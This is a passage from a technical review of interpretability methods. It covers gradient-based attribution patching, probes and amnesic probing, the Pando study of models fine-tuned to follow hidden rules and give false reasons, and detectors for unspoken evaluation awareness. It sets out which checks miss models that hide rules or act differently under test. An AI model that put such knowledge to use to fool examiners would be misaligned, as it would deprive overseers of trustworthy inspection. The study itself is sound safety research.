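Researchers use gradient estimates because real patching is slow. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component and prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers often use it to search for a circuit, the small set of components responsible for a behavior, and then patch only the most promising candidates.

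### A straight line in place of a curve

Let M(a) be the model's output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let a + δ be the activation that the component has on another input. Activation patching measures the actual change in the score:

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Attribution patching takes the slope at a and assumes that it stays the same all the way:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

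Taylor's theorem gives the error of this estimate,

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes, and Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

Suppose M(a) = 2a − a² and the patch moves the activation from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of +6. The real change is 6 − 9 = −3, because M rises only until a = 1 and then falls. The second derivative is −2, so the curvature term is ½ × (−2) × 9 = −9. Adding it to the estimate gives −3, which is exact here because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

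One method says that the patch strongly helps the answer and the other that it hurts, although nobody has touched the model.

### When the estimate goes wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how large these errors are in practice. By the formula above, an estimate is unreliable when the curvature term is large compared with the estimate itself. They turn this into a reliability score:

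$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, the score is 9/6 = 1.5. A score near or above 1 means curvature could change the size or even the sign of the result.

The curvature that makes gradient estimates inaccurate comes mostly from the rest of the network. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component's own response (local curvature), but a patch's effect also passes through all the later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate with local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving it uncorrected.

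Zhang and Wang therefore compute the curvature term for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass. For large patches, they split the path into several steps and correct the estimate at each one. The table shows some of their results from five model families. The error is the average over the five components with the largest real effects, divided by the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
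|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to" with the right name, here Anna. In the years task, it has to name an end year later than the start year. In the facts task, it has to complete a factual statement.

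The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where it more than doubled the error. The curve 1 − e^(−5x), which flattens as x increases, shows how this can happen. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Extrapolating from the slope at 0 gives an estimate of 5, and the one-step correction changes this to −7.5, which is further off and has the wrong sign. Using five steps gives 0.79, and using ten gives 0.95.

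Errors also depend on the type of component. The median error was 4% to 7% for a typical attention head. For neurons in the MLP blocks (the layers that process each word separately), it was 33% to 35% when the patch came before the neuron's activation function and about 4% to 6% when it came after. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide while testing a method that learns a ranking of components. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned ranking about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. Real interventions gave rankings close to the learned one.

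Attribution patching can misjudge an important head even when the median is low. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have been a reason to doubt the estimate, and the correction moved the head up to 12th place.

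The score also raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Since the threshold flagged 40% of all components, these figures imply that about one estimate in six was off by more than half in an unaltered model.

### From near-perfect agreement to none

How well attribution patching works can vary greatly between models built for the same job. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with real patching on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for instance by using synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text, and measured how each layer's activations affected the error in the predicted movement.

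For GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the attribution patching estimates and the real effects was 0.946. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors in π0.5 were in the direction of the effect. In four layers, attribution patching predicted an effect near zero or slightly positive, but the effect measured by real patching was strongly negative.

Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.097, so they were only part of the problem. The rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, so the estimates ordered the layers somewhat better but still got the sizes of their effects wrong. The two models take in language through different kinds of attention layers, which might explain the contrast, but they differ in other ways too.

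How well attribution patching matches real patching can differ even between copies of one design. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five versions of a tiny transformer to check nested brackets, then replaced each component's activation with its average over the data and compared the resulting change in the loss (the model's prediction error) with attribution patching's estimate. The correlations for the five versions were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. On Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the correlation was 0.05.

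McCann's explanation is that the slopes become small and noisy by the end of training. This makes sense for slopes of the average loss. Adjusting weights and biases during training can have largely the same effect as shrinking a component's output toward its average. If a small step in that direction still changed the average loss, training could have lowered the loss further by moving that way or the opposite way. The slope is therefore near zero on average, although removing the component entirely may do a lot of damage. Zhang and Wang instead measured the probability of one particular answer, and training need not drive that slope to zero. This may be why attribution patching did much better on their Pythia model.

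Integrated gradients corrected the estimates. With 32 steps between the average activation and the real one, the correlation exceeded 0.9995 for all five small transformers and reached 0.98 for Pythia-70m. As McCann points out, this isn't independent confirmation, because completeness guarantees that integrated gradients along that path equal the effect of the replacement, apart from numerical error.

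The same identity makes some of Zhang and Wang's results puzzling. They also ran integrated gradients separately for each attention head, and these estimates should approach the real patching effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M's names task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Curvature alone can't easily explain why the error didn't shrink with more steps. Perhaps the patch they estimated differed slightly from the one they carried out, in which case the table overstates how much of the error comes from the straight-line approximation.

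### Errors that repeat

The errors are systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. Errors on a single prompt often had the same sign, and the estimate for a given component tended to be wrong in the same way across prompts.

An examiner can improve gradient estimates with little computation by patching a small sample of components for real, finding the median error, and adding it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.2 too low, for example, every unmeasured estimate goes up by 0.2. The examiner then uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the computing time to patch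 the components with the largest estimates.

Corrections learned from earlier prompts are riskier. On factual prompts, they cut the error in each head's average effect by 75% to 79% without any new patches, but on the names task they increased the error for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 52%.

These results show that mismatches can keep recurring in the same components of ordinary models, so this pattern alone is not good evidence that a model was deliberately altered.

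### What patching one component at a time can miss

Activation patching gives the exact effect of one replacement, but people usually want to draw broader conclusions from it. If patching a head changes the output by 0.5, they may assume the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change elsewhere in the model.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one component at a time can't support that assumption. Suppose component A feeds component B, so that b = a whenever B runs normally, and both start at 0. Compare two possible mechanisms:

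$$M_1 = a + b \qquad\qquad M_2 = a + b + 5a(b - a)$$

| Experiment | a | b | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The extra term is zero if B responds normally to A or if A keeps its original value, and any patch made on its own meets one of these conditions. The extra term in the altered tax model was hidden in the same way, because it was zero for every real applicant.

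Kadu and colleagues then recorded activations from pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 185 runs in total. They used the recordings to estimate how visible an interaction of this kind would be if it existed. In 171 of the runs, patching both layers together would have made it more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, as patching them one at a time. They planned this analysis after collecting the data, and it shows what an experiment could detect, not whether the models contain such interactions.

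A direct test was more reassuring. If Y(u, v) is the output when A has the replacement value u and B has v, with 0 standing for the original value, the interaction is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

This is 0 for M₁ and 8 + 4 − 2 + 0 = 10 for M₂. Kadu and colleagues measured it for two groups of heads involved in the names task in GPT-2 small. "Name Mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and "S-Inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name. Changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover's output by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. The largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

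For these heads, a single-patch measurement carries over quite well. But S-Inhibition heads influence Name Movers mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to, and the test leaves this out because Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output themselves.

Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account would require interventions on every subset of components. This is infeasible for GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

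### Backup components and dormant pathways

Redundancy can make real patching more misleading than attribution patching. Suppose the output is the larger of two units, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.9, and the experimenter patches h₁ to 0. Attribution patching predicts a drop of 1, ten times the real drop of 0.1, because the output is h₂ after the patch. Even so, the prediction correctly identifies h₁ as the unit that was producing the output. Zhang and Wang's one-step correction wouldn't improve the estimate, because the output is linear on either side of the point where h₁ = h₂ and has no curvature to measure. Patching both units to 0 produces the full drop of 1.

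Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues found something similar in a language model when they first traced the names circuit in GPT-2 small. After they disabled the Name Mover heads, backup heads performed the same function. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described such self-repair more generally and called it the "Hydra effect". Wulff and Cangelosi suggest it as one possible reason why some late layers of their robot models had effects in the unexpected direction.

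Patching can also make the opposite error and find an effect where the model normally has none. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of units. Suppose unit c is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second but has no influence on the output, while unit d is 0 on both inputs but would change the output if it moved. Patching both units in full from the second input into the first changes only c, so the output stays the same. Patching only the direction that weights c and d equally moves each by −0.5, and the output changes because d has left its usual value. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the model uses the information in c.

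Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that patches can act through dormant pathways, and called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under the same definition. The dispute is partly about what should count as a correct explanation, but the problem is also a real risk in practice, and Kadu and colleagues still list it among the known limits of patching.

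### Circuits that depend on the method

Many claims about language models concern whole circuits, which vary even more than individual scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, using 1,000 examples per task and two fast attribution methods. EAP-IG averages slopes along a path between two inputs, and RelP replaces the slopes with relevance scores like those of LRP. Each example's circuit was the top 10% of components, and each task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

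The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits were almost entirely MLP blocks, where Arora and colleagues found gradient methods least reliable.

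Results look more stable within one method, but they may not be specific to the task. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the components in each example's circuit. Yet disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The method was apparently finding general components that the model needs for every task.

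Circuits of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Disabling the task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's, but the shared neurons made up only 4% of each example's circuit. An examiner who compared neuron circuits from two sets of prompts would find large differences even in an ordinary model.

The choice of examples matters too. According to Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components on which the runs consistently agree. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required level of agreement, the decision about such a component provably stays the same after up to

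$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Deleting 90% of the examples each time and requiring 95% agreement, for instance, gives r = 5.

This guarantee removes one benign cause of disagreement. It doesn't make the circuit faithful, because a search method that always returned the same wrong components would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what a different search method would find.

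### Settling a conflict between the two kinds of patching

When attribution patching and activation patching disagree about a component, the cause is usually approximation error or redundancy in an untampered model. The examiner can check for approximation error by running integrated gradients between the two activations with more and more steps. If the result approaches the activation patching effect, the linear approximation caused the disagreement. Patching the component together with its likely backups then shows whether redundancy was masking its effect.

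The first check also shows that this conflict is weak evidence of tampering. The identity between integrated gradients and patching holds for altered models as well as honest ones, as long as the output is differentiable along the path. If the two methods still disagree after a very large number of steps, that points to a mistake in the experiment, such as applying them to different outputs. Someone could widen the gap between attribution patching and real patching by giving a model steep, rapidly changing slopes, as in the altered BERT classifiers, but the gap is already wide in many ordinary models.

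## Probes and attributions on models that hide a rule

Attribution patching and activation patching aim to measure the same quantity, but a probe and a patching experiment can conflict even when both are right. The probe tests whether information is present in the activations, while patching tests whether the model uses it. Someone examining a model that hides its reasons mostly wants to know what information it uses, but its activations also contain plenty of information that doesn't affect its decisions.

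### Present but unused, or used but hard to find

Suppose a model receives two independent entries, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two internal units:

$$u = A \qquad\qquad h = A \oplus B$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model outputs h, and nothing depends on u. An examiner trains a probe to recover A from each unit, then patches each unit with its value from a run where A is flipped and B is unchanged.

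| Unit | Accuracy of a probe for A | Outputs that change after patching |
|---|---|---|
| u | 100% | 0% |
| h | 50% | 100% |

Like the idle unit c in the first toy model, u contains information that the model does not use. A affects the output only through h, but the probe on h does no better than chance at recovering A, because h = 1 fits A = 1 and B = 0 just as well as A = 0 and B = 1.

Both kinds of conflict occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but patching these activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

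Unused information can come from a model's earlier training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task, but probes still recovered it with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the models' pretrained word representations. In a related comparison, probes were 60% to 63% accurate when the models started with random word representations.

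High probe accuracy can be misleading in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe for parts of speech may really detect how common a word is, and that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

### Removing the information

One way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the activations and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, published in a journal in 2021, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction w that it relied on from each activation vector a:

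$$a' = a - \frac{w^\top a}{w^\top w}\,w$$

They then trained a new probe and repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
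| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, broad | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's performance depended on a property, although six properties are too few to establish a general pattern. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt performance. Removing parts of speech lowered it a lot, which contradicts the summary by Joshi and colleagues, mentioned at the start, that it barely dropped.

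However, some of that damage had nothing to do with grammar. To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three.

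They then tried two more precise methods, which removed only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Removing a similar number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, and removing detailed parts of speech lowered it to 65.4% and 71.0%. So BERT did use this information, but probably much less than the original figures suggest. Even these methods target only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still have access to the property in another form.

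A single probe can also mix information that a model uses with information that it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. If feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's output is roughly

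$$w^\top a \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the features once by the size of wᵀdᵢ, the probe's weight on each feature, and once by how steeply the model's answer responded to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements the researchers hadn't used for the rankings, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

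Part of the mismatch probably came from ranking features by weight alone. A feature with a large weight contributes little to the probe if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for activity, removing the selected features flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the features with the largest weights.

### Pando: 720 models with known rules

Nobody knows for certain which information an ordinary model uses. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions by rules the researchers had chosen. Each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of the ten fields in a description. For example, one model might recommend a car only if it gets at most 32 miles per gallon, and ignore the other nine fields.

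A third of the models gave the true rule as their reason, a third gave a confident but false reason based on entirely different fields, and a third were not trained to give reasons. The investigator was another language model, which saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then wrote down a rule. A different model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often its answers matched the original model's decisions.

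| Tool | What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No reasons | Misleading reasons | Faithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| The model's own reason | How it continued "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Gradient | How steeply the decision responds to each field's words | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | Similar scores, calculated with LRP-like rules | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
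| Logit lens | The words that each layer's activations would produce if the model stopped there | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features most relevant to the decision, with short descriptions | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of features leading from the input words to the decision | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% |

If the reasons were faithful, asking the model was the best approach. If they were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other internal tool gave a reliable gain. (Relevance patching belongs with the gradient methods here because, despite its name, it doesn't replace any activations.)

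A gain of 3 points is small given 90% confidence intervals of about 2 points on either side. The evidence is clearer on the simpler question of which fields the rule uses. When the models gave no reasons, investigators without a tool scored 61.6% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrongly named fields. The gradient raised this to 73.6% and relevance patching to 78.4%, while the other internal tools stayed between 60% and 63%. To predict decisions, the investigator also has to work out the thresholds, and for rules with four fields, accuracy was at most 61% with any tool.

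A simple program without access to the models' internals did about as well as the gradient. It generated many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and combined their predictions by vote. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without reasons and 78.5% for models with misleading ones. The program had the advantage of being built for decision-tree rules, but its results still suggest that the benefit of internal access is modest.

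Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of an ideal investigator, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where I is the information that the tool provides about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. The tool is useless if I is zero, as when a faithful reason already gives the whole rule. Otherwise the limit is loose, since about 0.007 bits are enough to allow a gain of 5 points. Real investigators can also do worse with more information. With faithful models, those who received the circuit-tracing output, which could run to 200,000 tokens (word pieces), did 2.3 points worse than those who had only the examples.

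### What the tools' scores depended on

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analyzed the tools' scores for five fields in 80 of the car models. A field might score high because it belongs to the hidden rule, or because the tool scores it high in every model. If a tool gives "condition" a 10 and "color" a 2 in every model, its scores contain no information about the rule.

The researchers separated these causes with a variance decomposition. They predicted the scores first from which field it was, then also from the field's value, and finally also from whether the field was in the rule. At each step they measured

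$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the prediction errors}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

which is the share of the variation that the prediction explains. The table shows how much each step added.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
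| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the distinctive features mostly tracked which fields the input contained, whether or not the model used them. Gradients tracked the decision much better. AUC here is how often a field's score was higher in a model that used the field than in one that didn't. It was about 90% for relevance patching, 85% for the gradient, and about 50%, no better than chance, for the other tools in the table.

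The result may somewhat understate what sparse autoencoders can find, because some of the failure may come from the descriptions of their features. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by looking for features whose automatically written descriptions mentioned it, and the descriptions of features ranked by gradient almost never did.

### Did anyone compare the tools?

Each investigator in the main experiment received only one tool, so Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether a disagreement between tools exposes a misleading reason. It might well do so, because the misleading reasons always named fields outside the rule, and relevance patching usually gave high scores to fields in the rule. An examiner could estimate a detection rate by counting how often the stated reasons conflict with the patching scores in the 240 models with misleading reasons, and a false-alarm rate by counting the conflicts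 in the 240 with faithful ones.

The closest attempt was an automated search in which an AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The best version combined relevance patching with the reason the model gave and a list of simple rules that fitted the examples. On models that gave misleading reasons, it was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching alone. The difference is within the margin of error, and the agent had also rewritten the investigator's instructions, so it isn't clear whether combining the tools helped.

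When one field dominated the attributions, the agent put it into the opening of the model's stated reason, for example by making the model continue from "yes, because the price". This would be a bad idea for anyone trying to detect deception, because the reason then automatically agrees with the attribution and can no longer serve as a check on it.

Pando also didn't include activation patching or a perturbation method. The search agent wasn't allowed to alter inputs, so it couldn't run the simple test of changing one field at a time.

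### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

The rule in a Pando model is the same for every input. Properties that vary from one prompt to the next are harder to detect, such as whether a model recognizes that a prompt is part of an evaluation. If a model behaves differently during tests, the results are misleading.

Probes can score well on this task if the labels are easy to predict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary user conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model tested. But the labels recorded only which dataset each prompt came from, so a probe could score well by detecting the topic or format, whether or not the model recognized a test.

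In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created better labels with an altered version of the language model Qwen3.5-27B. The model adds the sign § to its answer when it treats a prompt as an evaluation, but seldom mentions evaluation in its written reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign normally appeared in 5.0% of answers. It appeared in 94.3% when the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation, and in none when they told it that it wasn't.

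The sign is still an imperfect label for awareness. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. So without being told, the model responded mainly to questions that look like exam questions, and rarely to hints that a user might be testing its behavior.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it, using three kinds of detector built from the unaltered model:

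- Ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and six from reasoning in which the unaltered model did or didn't mention a test.
- The Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens that uses average slopes to estimate how later layers will transform an activation. The researchers measured how strongly it favored words such as "test" over words such as "customer".
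- Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The question was whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

The table gives the AUC measured just before the model began reasoning, when detection worked best. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning puzzles, and the other two sets contain prompts with hints that they may be tests.

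| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from 16 contrasting pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian Lens version | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle version | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the methods was reliable, and on Triggers all performed close to chance. The high scores on BBH mean little because each prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The researchers also picked the best versions after seeing the results, so those versions would probably do worse on new prompts. Even the best probe's median was below 0.692, a level that about one in twenty directions unrelated to evaluation would exceed.

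Donnelly and colleagues don't report how often the ten probes agreed on individual prompts, but some must have disagreed a lot. On WildChat, the best probe had an AUC of 0.794 and all four probes from contrasting statements were below 0.5, so they can't have ranked the conversations the same way. Even two probes trained on the same labels but fitted differently had median AUCs of 0.642 and 0.477. The paper also doesn't compare the probes with the other detectors prompt by prompt, but on EvalAwareBench, the Activation Oracle and the Jacobian Lens did better than chance while the best probe didn't. Disagreements like these would be poor evidence that a model is hiding something, since detectors that are close to guessing often disagree anyway.

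The researchers consider this an easy test because the model relied on obvious cues. Training can also make activation-based detectors unreliable, so a probe's failure to find a hidden rule is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

The direction from the 16 contrasting pairs was one of the worst detectors, with an AUC of only 0.477 on WildChat, but it gave Donnelly and colleagues considerable control over the sign. Adding it to the model's activations raised the share of WildChat answers containing the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the activations the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. This direction worked better than the others they tried adding, although telling the model whether it was in an evaluation had a larger effect (62.1% and 0.2%). They intervened in six layers but took the probe's reading from one, which may explain part of the contrast between control and detection.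 An examiner who saw only the intervention results could mistake the direction for a good detector, while the probe's score alone could suggest that it had nothing to do with the model's behavior.

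## What agreement between methods certifies

Whether an examiner should trust an answer more because several methods agree on it depends on why they agree. In the cases so far, some of the reasons justify more trust and others do not.

| Case | Tampering? | What the methods did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | No | Often conflicted |
| Provider picks the explanation | Borderline | The recipient saw one explanation and had nothing to compare |
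| Altered images | Yes | A change aimed at one heatmap method usually affected another much less |
| BERT classifiers with misleading gradients | Yes | The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed on the wrong words, but integrated gradients mostly didn't |
| Models with a separate rule for artificial inputs | Yes | LIME and SHAP could both miss the role of race, but LIME on a stand-in trained on real records usually conflicted with LIME on the model |
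| Networks altered to hide a feature | Yes | All six methods ranked the feature low |
| Attribution patching and activation patching | No | Agreed closely on one robot model and not at all on another |
| Language models with hidden rules | Some gave false reasons | Gradient methods tracked the rule and most other tools didn't |

Methods disagreed about untampered models and agreed on misleading answers about tampered ones. Disagreement was most useful for the BERT classifiers and the models with two rules, where the examiner had a second method without the weakness the manipulator had exploited.

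### Spread and error

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging heatmaps with an identity that also shows how little agreement can prove. Let T be the true explanation, Eⱼ the explanation from method j, J the number of methods and Ē their average. Each method's error has two parts:

$$E_j - T = (\bar E - T) + (E_j - \bar E)$$

Now square both sides and average over the methods. The cross term contains the average of Eⱼ − Ē, which is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. This leaves

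$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - T\|^2 = \|\bar E - T\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar E\|^2$$

The average error of the methods equals the error of the averaged explanation plus the spread between the methods. An examiner can calculate the spread but not the other two terms, because they depend on T.

Suppose a feature's true score is 0 and three methods return 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their squared errors are 0.81, 1.00 and 1.21, which average about 1.007. The averaged explanation is 1.0, so its squared error is 1, and the spread around it is only about 0.007. The examiner sees close agreement among three methods that are all wrong by about 1.

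Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement because it puts a lower limit on their error. If two methods return 0 and 1 for a quantity with one true value, at least one of them must be off by 0.5 or more. Close agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error.

Even that conclusion requires a single true explanation, which Rieger and Hansen explicitly assume. Occlusion and SHAP scored the first toy function differently because they measure different quantities, and each computed its own exactly. They share no true explanation T, so the difference between their scores isn't an error.

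More methods help only with errors that the methods don't share. If every method has the same error b, plus an independent error of its own with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

Using ten methods instead of one removes 90% of the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Rieger and Hansen call the spread "epistemic uncertainty", but that name is misleading when b is large, because the spread can vanish while the examiner is still badly wrong.

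The identity also compares the average with a typical method, not with the best one. Rieger and Hansen compared heatmaps with the regions people had marked as important in ninety photographs. The averaged heatmaps scored between 0.63 and 0.66 for similarity on three networks, about the same as the best single methods. Averaging only the two best methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, gave 0.65 to 0.70. Choosing good methods seems to matter at least as much as using many, although a heatmap can resemble human judgment without being faithful to the network.

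### Two checks that miss the same models

The same problem affects checks that give a simple pass or fail. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of tampered models. If their misses are independent, a tampered model passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same models, the figure is still 20% and the second check has added nothing. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, then

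$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16\rho$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

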